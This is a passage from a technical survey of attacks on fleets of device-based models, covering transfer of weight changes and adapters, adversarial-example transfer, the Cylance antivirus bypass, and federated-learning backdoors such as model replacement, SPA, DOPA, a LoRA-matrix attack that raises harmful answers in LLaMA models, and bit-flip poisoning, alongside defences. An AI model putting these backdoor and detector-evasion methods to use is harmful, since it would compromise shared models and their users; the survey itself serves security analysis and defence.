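The borrowed difference produced most of the improvement that Meta's own training did, and slightly more on following instructions. A second experiment resembles an attack more closely, because it added a narrow skill to a finished model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the fine-tuned 3.0 model's. The same procedure raised the Malagasy score from 27.6 to 32.3 but slightly lowered the Sinhala score, from 33.0 to 32.3. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned 3.0 model, so there was little to gain.

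To find out when this works, they used OLMo 2, a language model whose developers also published snapshots from the middle of its training. They took three snapshots from the first stage of training, which used general web text, and two from a short second stage on better data. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics problems and tried each difference on the other snapshots. These are the results for the last snapshot, which scored 65.5 before anything was added:

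| Source of the added difference | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| First stage, after 300,000 steps | 19.6 |
| First stage, after 600,000 steps | 17.3 |
| First stage, after 929,000 steps (its end) | 70.3 |
| Second stage, after 6,000 steps | 77.1 |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5 |

Differences from the two nearest snapshots helped, and the nearest one beat the model's own fine-tuning. Differences from the two furthest ruined it.

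The number of training steps between two models is a poor predictor of how well a change transfers. The difference from 600,000 steps raised the score of the snapshot at 929,000 steps from 24.4 to 39.8. Applied to a snapshot only 6,000 steps into the second stage, the same difference cut the score from 64.5 to 25.9. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when two models lie in a linearly connected region, meaning that the network doesn't get much worse anywhere along the straight line between their weights.

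Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, found something similar with adapters. An adapter usually stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the device uses W + BA in place of the weight matrix W. Xu and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama 3.1, then trained the underlying model further on biomedical papers, shopping reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. At every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original model but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last. They suggest that the news articles may have resembled the original training data, which would have made the last round less disruptive.

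Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how strongly the old adapter and the change in the base model are applied. On a task of sorting newsgroup messages, combining the two at full strength gave a starting accuracy of 35.6 percent. With the adapter at 1.9 times its strength and the base model's change at 0.6, it was 77.2 percent. As in the example with three devices, a stronger push made up for a mismatch, though this case is more complicated. They found the right strengths by trying them on the task with the changed model, which the single-device attacker doesn't have, so the attacker would have to guess.

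### Phones with personal adapters

A phone that learns its owner's habits is an example of a device with a local difference. Every phone of a given model has the same base network, but each may also have its own adapter, trained on private data. The local difference ℓ_i is then the product BA, which the phone stores separately from the common weights. An attacker who captures the phone can therefore tell the common weights from the local difference, which they could not do with a camera that had adjusted its weights directly.

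*Heirloom* (2026) examines what happens to these adapters when the maker changes the base network. Chen, Ni and colleagues trained adapters to predict how each of 19 people would tag films, then replaced the base network, Qwen3-4B, with a later version that has the same architecture but different weights. The old adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and got worse for 18 of the 19 people. With the new base network, the old adapters also got 23 percent of the previously correct answers wrong.

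A 7-point loss when an update is moved to a phone with newer software is annoying for the phone's owner, but it would be a good result for an attacker. The comparison is loose because film tagging has 15 possible answers and depends on subtle preferences, while an attack may need only one crude effect.

A change built on one generation of a model may not work on the next. The step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B reduces the number of layers from 28 to 24, replaces three quarters of the attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another) with another type, and expands the vocabulary from about 152,000 to 248,000 entries, so an adapter built for the old model cannot attach to the new one. Chen and colleagues also report that, according to Apple's documentation, each adapter works with only one version of its base model, and that this model changed at least three times between mid-2025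 and June 2026. An attacker's captured copy therefore goes out of date, and an adapter or added difference built on it may soon work only on phones that have not been updated.

### Same architecture, separate training

A change built on one network may not work on another, even if both have the same architecture and do the same job. Rinaldi and colleagues tested this with two image models that had the same layers but were trained on different sets of images. They fine-tuned one to recognise traffic signs and added the resulting change in its weights to the other. The second model's accuracy rose only from 48.3 to 49.3 percent, whereas fine-tuning it directly would have raised it to more than 98 percent. In a test with language models, the average score over five tasks fell from 43.5 to 42.1 percent.

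One reason is that copies of a single trained model all inherit the same order of units. This order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units in a layer, together with all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, but many of its weights are in different places. Nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same order, so a weight change that strengthens the unit for red triangles in one network may land on a unit for tree bark in a separately trained one. The shared order is a considerable advantage for someone attacking a fleet, because a change built on one copy reaches the same units in the others.

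Rinaldi and colleagues found that the failed differences still contained a lot of useful information. When they kept only the entries that pushed a weight in the same direction as the second model's own fine-tuning, accuracy on traffic signs reached 82.9 percent. Selecting those entries exactly requires fine-tuning the second model first, but they could approximate the selection by computing that model's gradients on a few labelled pictures. With one picture per class, accuracy was 60.9 percent.

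Other methods try to transfer differences between models of different sizes. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) aims to construct a new difference for the second model that has a similar effect on each layer. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) does this by matching the signals that the two models produce inside their layers. This requires access to both models, which a developer who owns them has. The single-device attacker has only one, and if they could read the second, they would not need to transfer anything to it.

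These experiments make it plausible that a malicious difference would work across a fleet of near-copies, which normally differ less than Llama 3.0 and 3.1 do. The evidence is indirect, because the changes tested were meant to improve the models. An attacker may want something more delicate, such as a backdoor, and a high average score on mathematics is little evidence that a backdoor would transfer. But an attacker who only wants the detectors to stop working might be satisfied with the kind of mismatch that lowered OLMo 2's score from 65.5 to 17.3.

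### Transfer of altered inputs

An adversarial example transfers if two models make the same mistake on the same altered picture, so their units don't have to be in the same order. Altered inputs can therefore work even between networks with unrelated weights, as with the substitute models that Hu and colleagues trained.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) made the most direct measurements for models on devices in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They consider a company that keeps a large image classifier on its server and publishes a smaller version for phones. The attacker reads the small version and uses it to attack the large one. The same situation arises in a fleet when new cameras run the full detector and old ones run a compressed version.

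They report a relative fooling rate, which is the accuracy loss caused by examples built on the small model, divided by the loss caused by examples built on the target itself. A rate of 1 means that the small model is as useful to the attacker as the target. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, for a quick one-step attack and a stronger ten-step attack.

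| Model in the attacker's hands | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The target with its numbers shortened to 8 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The target with about half its connections removed | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A smaller network trained to imitate the target | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| The same architecture, trained again from scratch | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| A different small architecture (SqueezeNet), trained from scratch | 0.11 | 0.45 |

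Compression gave almost no protection, so cameras running versions of a detector compressed to different degrees are nearly as vulnerable as cameras running identical copies. Training from scratch helped more, but the ten-step attack still kept two thirds of its effect.

A published model helps even more if the attacker can also send test pictures to the target and see how it scores them. Without a model to start from, Hong and colleagues needed about 3,000 queries per picture and succeeded 28 percent of the time. With the 8-bit version, they needed about 14 queries per picture and always succeeded. A shared online service might let strangers send such queries, though a camera across the street normally wouldn't.

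The effect also appeared in a commercial product, Amazon's SageMaker Edge, which produced device models that behaved identically to the server models. Attacks succeeded nearly every time. The result for Google's AutoML was much weaker. The published device model raised the relative fooling rate of the one-step attack to 0.14, compared with at most 0.05 for unrelated models, and did not help the ten-step attack. Hong and colleagues had to approximate the gradients of Google's model, and the service rounded pixel values, which can erase very small alterations. REOM, which Zhou and colleagues published two years later, would remove the need to approximate gradients for many models, but it would not prevent the rounding.

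#### What fine-tuning does to transfer

Cameras that adjust to their own streets have each, in effect, been fine-tuned a little. To test how much fine-tuning protects a model, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target for 200 passes through the training pictures. The relative fooling rate of the one-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but that of the ten-step attack stayed at about 1. An attacker who could send queries needed about 70 per picture instead of 20. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data therefore hinders a simple attack but does little against a more thorough one. Fine-tuning on each owner's own pictures might make the models differ more, but they did not test that.

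They then fine-tuned with the explicit aim of making the two models disagree. Models whose gradients at the input are similar tend to fall for the same alterations, so the method, similarity-unpairing, minimises

ordinary training loss + λ × similarity of the two models' input gradients,

where λ sets how much the similarity counts. With λ = 1, only 20 passes of this training cut the relative fooling rate from 0.83 to 0.08 for the one-step attack and from 1.00 to 0.09 for the ten-step attack, and accuracy stayed at about 91 percent. With λ = 10, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the ten-step attack recovered to 0.86, so pushing harder is not always better.

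Twenty passes of the right kind of training had a far larger effect than 200 passes of ordinary training, which suggests that how two models differ matters more than how much training separates them. The formula s − G·d doesn't account for this because it treats every unit of distance as equally harmful to the attack.

The gains were smaller once the device model was also compressed. When it used 8-bit numbers, the ten-step attack still had a relative fooling rate of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and a thousand classes. Hong and colleagues wanted to protect one server model from attacks built on one published model. Making a whole fleet of models disagree with one another is harder, and the section "Making each device's model different" covers it.

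#### Products with a common ancestor

Transfer can also extend beyond one maker's fleet. Many developers fine-tune a public network instead of training one from scratch, and they often leave its early layers unchanged. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, looked for Android apps with models made this way. They compared each app's model with a public collection to identify the model it came from and which layers the developers had kept. Then they fine-tuned the same public model as a stand-in for the app's model and used it to build adversarial examples.

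The attack succeeded on 38 of 53 apps (71.7 percent), including apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs. Huang and Chen had access to each app's own model when they built the stand-in, so they were not attacking an unseen device. But they made the adversarial examples on the stand-in, and these could also fool the app's model because both models had inherited much of the same network. An attacker who studies the detector in one brand of door camera may also be able to fool the detectors in other brands that started from the same public model.

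### Chips that make every copy different

Devices with the same weights can still behave differently if they use some experimental chips. Compute-in-memory chips save energy by multiplying and adding inside the memory, using electrical currents instead of binary arithmetic. Converters on the chip then turn the summed currents into digital numbers. Small manufacturing flaws give each converter a fixed error, and the pattern of errors is different on every chip.

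Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, studied this in simulation. The errors make the network less accurate, so they fine-tuned the weights on each chip until it had learned to live with its own flaws. They did this to recover the accuracy, but it also gave every chip a slightly different model. They then built adversarial examples on one chip and showed them to another, using CIFAR-10 pictures and two image classifiers:

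| Network | Accuracy without attack | Attacked chip | Another chip, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8 | 89–91% | 0% | 62–65% |
| DenseNet-40 | 91–92% | 0% | 85–87% |

The attack hardly carried over to the second chip for DenseNet-40, but with VGG-8 that chip still lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, which would be enough for an attacker who can try more than one pattern.

A chip's behavior depended on its hardware errors as well as its weights, so knowing the weights was not enough to know the model. Huang, Jiang and Yu also let the attacker read the fine-tuned weights from the target chip and build adversarial examples on an ordinary computer without the chip's errors. Against these examples, the chip kept 83 percent accuracy in the VGG-8 design with the largest errors and 51 percent in the one with the smallest. The weights also depend heavily on the chip they were tuned for.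 In one DenseNet-40 design, they gave 91 percent accuracy on their own chip but 20 percent on a computer without its errors. On hardware like this, even a complete replacement file would not make every device behave alike, because it cannot replace the converters.

These results probably make the defence look stronger than it is. They come from an attack that searches for the smallest alteration that works, which tends to leave little margin. Under the formula s − G·d, such examples should transfer badly. An attacker targeting other chips would accept a more visible alteration to get a larger s.

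In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran an image classifier on an IBM chip that stores weights as electrical conductances. Writing the weights to the chip introduces errors once, and reading them introduces errors that change each time. Attacks were less effective on this chip than on digital hardware, even when the attacker had full access to it.

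They also state that examples built on one such chip are specific to it and so can't be used to attack many devices at once. Their experiments don't fully support this claim, because they compared the chip with a software model of it and with digital hardware, not with a second chip. The simulated attack on VGG-8 suggests that some of the effect would carry over. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as manufacturers build more precise chips, so a camera maker should not rely on it for long.

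### The Cylance antivirus bypass

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) is the security company's own account of using one copy of a model to attack a commercial product. Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. Cylance shipped the network inside the product, so every customer had a copy, including anyone who bought the software to study it. The model file was encrypted, but the product also contained what was needed to decrypt it.

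The researchers studied their copy and found that the network was strongly biased in favour of one video game. They used this bias to alter malicious files so that the network rated them harmless, without changing what the programs did. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a sample of 384.

This was an attack through the input, but unlike a printed pattern, it could not be spoiled by a change of angle or light. A file reaches every computer with exactly the same bytes, so it gets the same rating wherever the same version of the model is running. The researchers tested it only on their own machines, but that is enough to show that it works on identical copies.

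The reported success rates are shares of files, not of customers. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, reports a rate of about 85 percent, while Cylance's own tests found 50 percent. The warning describes the effort needed to find a working alteration as low. A file that got past one unpatched copy would have got past every other unpatched copy of the same version.

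Using one model everywhere also made the repair quick. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and began sending out a fix automatically on 21 July. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published method but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for similar methods. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight had no way to check this.

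## Sending a crafted update through shared training

An attacker who knows a weight change that would ruin every camera's detector may still have no way to get it onto the other cameras. Federated learning can provide a way, because the maker collects weight changes from the cameras, combines them and sends the result to the whole fleet. Google and Apple use federated learning for their phone keyboards, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SPA*.

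All the attacks in this section change the shared weights. Most also need a trigger, which somebody has to put in front of a camera later.

### A round of federated learning

Suppose the cameras learn from their owners, who tap a button when an alert was false. The maker doesn't want to collect pictures of people's front doors, so it leaves the pictures on the cameras and trains in rounds:

1. The server picks n cameras and sends them the current shared weights, w.
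2. Each camera trains these weights for a short time on its own pictures.
3. Camera i sends back δ_i, the difference between its new weights and w.
4. The server averages the differences, adds the average to w, and sends out the result.

With equal shares for all participants, the new weights are

w_new = w + (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n) / n.

Someone who controls the software on one participating camera receives the shared weights whenever the server picks that camera for training. The camera needs the weights to train, so the attacker doesn't have to snoop on a memory bus or measure radio emissions to get them. The attacker can also alter everyone's model by sending a crafted update through the normal training process. The maker's digital signature doesn't prevent this, because the maker signs the new weights and sends them out.

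The local difference also matters less here, because a change that survives the averaging becomes part of the common weights and reaches every camera in the same form. The attacker's main problem is that the crafted update is averaged with updates from the other n − 1 participants.

### Dilution and model replacement

Suppose 100 cameras take part in a round and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker has trained a backdoored copy of the detector, with weights w\*. If they send the difference w\* − w, the server divides it by 100, so a weight that is now 0.2 and needs to be 0.7 moves by only 0.005. The other 99 cameras are not training toward the backdoor, so the next round starts almost where this one did.

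In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described a way around this, called model replacement. The attacker multiplies the difference by the number of participants and sends

n × (w\* − w).

The server's division by n cancels the multiplication, and the old weights drop out:

w_new = w\* + (sum of the honest differences) / n.

In the example, the camera sends 50 instead of 0.5. The server divides this by 100, and the weight becomes 0.7 plus whatever the honest cameras add.

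Model replacement works best when training is nearly finished. Early on, the differences that honest devices send are large and tend to point the same way, so they move the model away from w\* in the same round. Near convergence, when more training barely changes the model, the differences are small and partly cancel out.

The attack still works when the server only averages participants' updates. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers in *CARVY-FL* with 100 participants, all of whom took part in every round. With one to three malicious participants, the backdoor worked nearly 100 percent of the time.

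An attacker who wants the detectors to stop working could use the same method to send an update that ruins the shared model. But the maker would see the accuracy collapse and could return to an earlier version. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still does well on ordinary tests.

### An early experiment with one malicious participant

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a single malicious participant at about the same time as Bagdasaryan and colleagues. In their main experiment, ten participants trained a classifier on small pictures of clothing, and all ten took part in every round. The attacker wanted the shared model to label one specific picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The attacker did not alter the picture, so this was neither an adversarial example nor a backdoor with an added trigger.

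The attacker trained only on the wrong label and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After three rounds, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it went on to learn the rest of its task well. Without the multiplication, the attack failed even when the attacker added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture to their training data.

A server that inspected the contributions could have caught this attacker, because adding only the malicious difference to the shared model made the model much less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the attacker also train for accuracy on ordinary pictures and keep its contribution close to the average of the previous round's honest contributions. The best version of this attack passed both an accuracy check and a comparison with the other contributions in almost every round.

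These results show that one participant can be enough for the attack to work, but the conditions were easy. The attacker was one of ten participants and, in most tests, had to change the model's answer for only one picture.

### Limiting the size of a contribution

The camera that sent 50 where other cameras send perhaps 0.01 is easy to spot. A simple defense is to cap the size of each contribution, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the size exceeds some limit B, the server scales the contribution down to size B or rejects it.

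One participant can then move the shared model by at most B/n in a round. If the backdoored weights w\* are at a distance D from the current ones, the attacker needs at least

n × D / B

contributions to get there, unless the honest participants happen to push the same way. With n = 100, D = 5 and B = 1, that is 500 contributions instead of one. This is a rough guide, because a different set of weights with the same backdoor may lie closer.

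*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such a cap works on handwritten digits, with 30 participants in each round, and on CIFAR-10, with 40. The attacker controlled one participant and tried to make the model classify sevens as ones or green cars as birds.

Without a cap, an attacker could plant the backdoor with a single contribution, scaled up by a factor of 30 for the digits and 100 for CIFAR-10 and sent in the fifth round, when the model was already accurate. A single contribution failed under a cap, even in three attacks designed with the cap in mind. An attacker who contributed in every round kept the backdoor working more than 95 percent of the time on the digits and more than 80 percent on CIFAR-10, but a suitable cap also prevented this, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

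The right limit is hard to set in advance because honest contributions shrink during training. A limit that suits the first rounds later lets the attacker send contributions much larger than the honest ones, while a limit that is too tight slows honest learning. Lycklama and colleagues got good results by setting the limit in each round to 1.5 times the median size of the contributions. The median is more robust than the average because a few participants who lie about the size of their contributions can barely change it.

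#### Rare inputs

The cap worked much less well when the attacker chose an unusual target. In one case, the attacker targeted sevens written in the European style, with a bar through the stem, instead of ordinary sevens. On CIFAR-10, the target was aeroplanes in one airline's colours, which the normal training pictures did not include.

A single contribution still failed under the cap, but an attacker who took part in every round gradually inserted the backdoor. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Backdoors for common pictures stayed below a 10 percent success rate throughout.

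Honest participants protect the model by training it on similar pictures with the right labels, but they seldom have such pictures of rare things, so little counteracts the attacker's update and a small one can be enough. The attacker hardly needs to scale up the update, since participants who followed the training rules and only mislabelled their own pictures also did fairly well. A cap on update size strict enough to stop this would also make it harder for the model to learn about real but unusual cases.

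Adding a trigger can turn a common picture into a rare one. When Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial pattern to the common pictures, the backdoor's success under the cap rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. For the door cameras, a burglar wearing an unusual hat would be a rare input that the attacker can produce at will.

The danger also depends on how often the server picks the attacker's camera. If it picks 100 of the 100,000 cameras in each round, any one camera gets a turn about once every 1,000 rounds. Model replacement needs only one turn, so a single captured camera is a real danger to a maker without a cap. An attack that needs 75 turns would take about 75,000 rounds, and honest training would have about 1,000 rounds between turns to wear the backdoor away. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to control more than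 1 percent of the participants to take part steadily, which in the largest systems means hundreds of thousands of devices.

### Replacing the average

A server can also combine the contributions in a way that gives extreme values less influence. Suppose five cameras propose to change a weight by 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 50. The average is about 10, but the median is 0.02. Researchers have proposed many such rules, often under the name of robust aggregation:

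- **Median:** for each weight, the server takes the middle value.
- **Trimmed mean:** it drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- **Krum:** it adopts the one contribution that lies closest to its neighbours and ignores all the others.
- **FLTrust:** it computes a contribution of its own from trusted data and gives less influence to those that point in a different direction.
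- **FLAME:** it sorts the contributions into clusters, leaves out those that don't fit, shrinks large ones and adds a little noise.

These rules work if malicious contributions look different from honest ones. In the clothing experiment, Bhagoji and colleagues made theirs look similar, and Krum adopted the attacker's contribution in 26 of 40 rounds. This gave the attacker more influence than averaging would have, because Krum doesn't dilute the contribution it picks. The median did no better. With it, the shared model was about 90 percent confident in the wrong answer in 11 of 14 rounds, even though the attacker didn't scale its contribution.

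Both rules came with proofs that training would still converge on a useful model. The rules partly achieved this, but a model that is useful overall can still misclassify one image of a sandal.

### SPA and DOPA, two backdoors from one participant

Two papers from 2025 gave the attacker a harder task. In both, the attacker controls one of 100 participants, the server picks ten at random each round, and the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses.

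| | SPA | DOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack period | 100 rounds, after 2,000 rounds of honest training | 50 rounds, starting from a trained model |
| Expected contributions by the attacker | About 10 | About 5 |
| Pictures | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet |
| Defences tested | 6 | 12 |

#### SPA

An ordinary backdoor adds a separate rule to the model, which tends to cause internal oddities that several defences search for. Zhu and colleagues instead train their copy of the model until pictures with the trigger produce nearly the same signals inside the network as real pictures of the chosen class. They also keep the signals for ordinary pictures close to those of the unaltered shared model, so that their update looks like normal learning.

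They also adjust the trigger itself. They search for a pattern that already pushes the shared model towards the chosen answer, then strengthen its effect through training.

At the end of the attack period, SPA's backdoor worked at least 98 percent of the time on all three image datasets, both without a defence and against each of the six defences. A standard backdoor worked 67 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence and less than 1 percent of the time under FLAME. Without the adjusted trigger, SPA's rate on CIFAR-10 was 68 percent, so the trigger accounts for much of the difference.

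Zhu and colleagues also found that the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90 percent for more than 900 rounds after the attacker stopped. That test had three malicious participants, so it is weaker evidence about an attacker with one device. They report that the backdoor also lasted in a smaller test with a single attacker.

#### DOPA

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that honest participants train on different data. One camera records a busy street and another a farm track, so their updates move the shared model in different directions. A trigger that works on the current model may stop working after a few more training rounds.

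The attacker can't see the other participants' data, so they imitate the variety on their own device. They make several copies of the shared model, three by default, and train each briefly on a different part of their own data and at a different speed. Then they look for a trigger δ that works on all the copies, by minimising

the average over k of L(f_k(x with δ), y).

Here f_k is the k-th copy and, as before, L is the loss and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. When similar changes to the trigger work across the copies, the search takes a larger step. Finally, the attacker trains the shared model on pictures with this trigger and sends the resulting change in the model to the server whenever the server selects the attacker's device.

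An attacker who has captured one device knows only that device's weights. One way around this is to make plausible variants of those weights and craft an update that works on all the variants.

The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for one malicious participant and a ResNet18 classifier. In the second column of results, the participants' data differ much more from one another.

| How the server combines contributions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, very different data | TinyImageNet |
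|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Average with a size cap | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Median | 100 | 76 | 20 |
| FLAME | 99 | 100 | 2 |
| FLTrust | 46 | 38 | 99 |
| Krum | 43 | 47 | 1 |

DOPA beat most of the defences on CIFAR-10, including a cap of 1.0. Tightening the cap to 0.1 only reduced its success rate to 91 percent. FLAME did almost nothing on CIFAR-10 but stopped the attack almost completely on TinyImageNet, which has larger pictures and more classes. FLTrust cut the success rate by about half on CIFAR-10 but gave no protection on TinyImageNet. Qin and colleagues ran all the experiments with one random seed, so some of these numbers might change with a different seed.

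#### When the trigger works without the backdoor

In some runs with Krum, the server never adopted a contribution from the attacker, yet the final model still gave the attacker's answer 40 to 50 percent of the time when the trigger was present. To check this, Qin and colleagues added the trigger to pictures and tested them on a model trained only by honest participants, which gave the attacker's answer 50 percent of the time.

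So the trigger is partly an adversarial example. The 43 percent under Krum is roughly what the trigger achieves by itself, so Krum may have blocked the weight change almost entirely. This probably also helps explain why a size cap did so little. The cap limits how far the attacker can move the model, but the trigger already works half the time, so a small change is enough. SPA's trigger also exploits weaknesses the model already has, so the same may be true of SPA.

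An attacker who had captured one camera could use such a trigger without taking part in the training. The attack would come through the input, so a defence that inspects contributions to training could not stop it.

In these experiments, DOPA's trigger was a five-by-five-pixel patch in the top left corner of every picture. A burglar would have trouble keeping it in the same corner of the frame while walking up to a door. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are unlikely to appear unless the attacker can manipulate the input.

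#### How far to trust the success rates

Both papers compare their attacks with A3FL, a 2023 backdoor attack that also adjusts its trigger. They both test A3FL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 model and one malicious participant in 100. Against FLAME, A3FL succeeded 98.6 percent of the time in SPA's tests and 8.1 percent in DOPA's.

The attacker had about twice as many turns in SPA's tests, and the settings differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that success rates from one set-up are a poor guide to those in another. Differences between participants' data can even reverse a result. When Qin and colleagues increased these differences, A3FL's success rate under Krum rose from 11 to 71 percent, because the honest contributions were so scattered that the malicious one no longer stood out.

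In these studies, one participant is also 1 percent of the system. In the fleet of 100,000 cameras with 100 picked per round, one camera would need about 5,000 rounds to make DOPA's five contributions, instead of 50, and the server would divide each contribution by 100 instead of 10. Neither paper tested anything close to this scale.

### Adapters for language models

Sending all the differences for a large language model would take too much data, so participants often train an adapter and send only that. The adapter changes the model by the product of its two matrices, BA. For simplicity, some servers average everyone's B and everyone's A separately, then multiply the averages.

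The result differs from the average of the products. Suppose two participants have matrices that each hold a single number. One sends B = 1 and A = 1, and the other sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the two updates represent the same change, but the averages of B and A are both zero, so the model doesn't change.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, point out that the same shortcut creates a security problem. If the server checks B and A separately, each can look normal while their product is malicious. Capping the size of each matrix limits the size of the product but not its direction, so a participant who sends B = 1 and A = −1 passes any check on size even though the product is the reverse of what the others want.

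In the attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker first trains an adapter that makes the model give false or harmful answers. Over many rounds, the attacker then sends matrices that pull the shared averages towards that adapter but stay as close to those averages as honest participants' matrices do. The researchers tested this on five language models, with ten participants who all took part in every round. Two of the ten were malicious and worked independently. The researchers argue that one would be enough to exploit the flaw, but they didn't test that in their main experiments.

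None of the three detectors they tried caught more than 1.2 percent of the malicious contributions. The effect on the models was modest, however:

| Model | Openly malicious answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The paper's most striking result is an 833 percent increase, from 0.8 to 7.6 percent of answers, when LLaMA-7B was asked about geography and engineering. The results for general quality are less clear. For LLaMA-13B, the text reports that the attack lowered the overlap with reference answers from 0.83 to 0.71, but the results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83.

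The obvious remedy is for the server to check the product BA as well. The server loses some of the efficiency that made adapters attractive, but much less than it would lose by giving them up.

### Faults in a participant's memory

The attacks so far assume that the attacker controls what a participating device sends. *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips* (Vuillod, Hector and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can only disturb the device's memory. The participant is honest, but the attacker uses a program on the same machine to flip a few bits of the weights during training. The participant then unknowingly sends the damaged weights to the server.

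The attacker prepares on their own copy of the public model that the maker used as the starting point for training. They choose a trigger and a set of bits that together make the model give a wrong answer. Any wrong answer will do, because the attacker doesn't know what task the participants are training the model for.

Dilution is a problem here too, and the attacker can't solve it by multiplying, because a flip changes a weight by a fixed amount. If n participants hold about the same value w and the attacker turns one copy into w', the average is

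((n − 1) × w + w') / n.

With n = 5, changing 0.2 to 0.7 on one device moves the shared weight to 0.3. To move the weight further, the attacker has to wait until the server picks that device again and then flip another bit. The attacker can plan the whole sequence of flips in advance if the honest participants barely change the weight.

| ResNet-18 | Flips in total | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, 5 picked per round | 165 | 19 |
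| 100 participants, 10 picked per round | 347 | 44 |

The attack reached a 94 percent success rate in the smaller system with at most ten flips per turn. On ResNet-18, the backdoor persisted for more than 1,000 rounds.

Vuillod and colleagues simulated the flips rather than causing them in real memory. Their results also depend on training that barely changes the weights. When they made the training steps ten times larger, the attack usually failed, but the faults disrupted the ordinary training, which would at least alert the maker.

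A tight size cap stopped the basic attack. A more careful version got past most caps by flipping several bits of the same weight in one turn, so the changes nearly cancelled out. This version needed about four times as many flips, and Vuillod and colleagues consider it unrealistic with the memory faults they have in mind.

### Training several models and taking a vote

The maker can also divide the participants into groups and train a separate model in each. Nakada and colleagues divide 100 participants into groups, usually 20, and classify each picture by a vote of all the models. A malicious participant can take over their own group's model completely but can't alter the others.

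This allows a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker sends. Suppose 15 models give the right answer for a picture and 5 agree on a wrong one. One malicious participant can change the vote to 14 against 6 at worst. Four malicious participants in different groups can change it to 11 against 9, which still gives the right answer.

A wider usual margin lets the system tolerate more malicious participants. Nakada and colleagues widen it by mixing participants with different kinds of data in every group. In their experiments with handwritten digits, each participant had examples of only two of the ten digits. With 50 examples per participant, the system guaranteed more than 80 percent accuracy with up to five malicious participants, compared with two when the groups were chosen at random.

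The paper contrasts this with ordinary federated learning, where the guaranteed accuracy with one malicious participant is nearly zero. That figure comes from assuming that a malicious participant fully controls any model they help to train, not from testing attacks. Ordinary federated learning has only one model, so under this assumption a single malicious participant controls it.

Voting is a good defense against a single-device attacker because one captured camera can influence only one of the 20 models. But each camera would have to run 20 detectors instead of one, or send its pictures to a server that does, and both are hard to accept in a product meant to be inexpensive and private. The server also groups participants by inferring what kind of data they have from the contributions they send, so an attacker may be able to influence which group the captured camera joins.

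### Encrypted contributions

Most of these defences require inspecting each contribution, which conflicts with privacy. An observer can learn a good deal from a contribution about the pictures it was computed from, and can sometimes reconstruct them. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the contributions to the server.

The participants do this by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three cameras want to send 1, 2 and 3, and their masks are 7, −4 and −3. The server receives 8, −2 and 0. None of these numbers reveals anything by itself, but they add up to 6, as the originals do.

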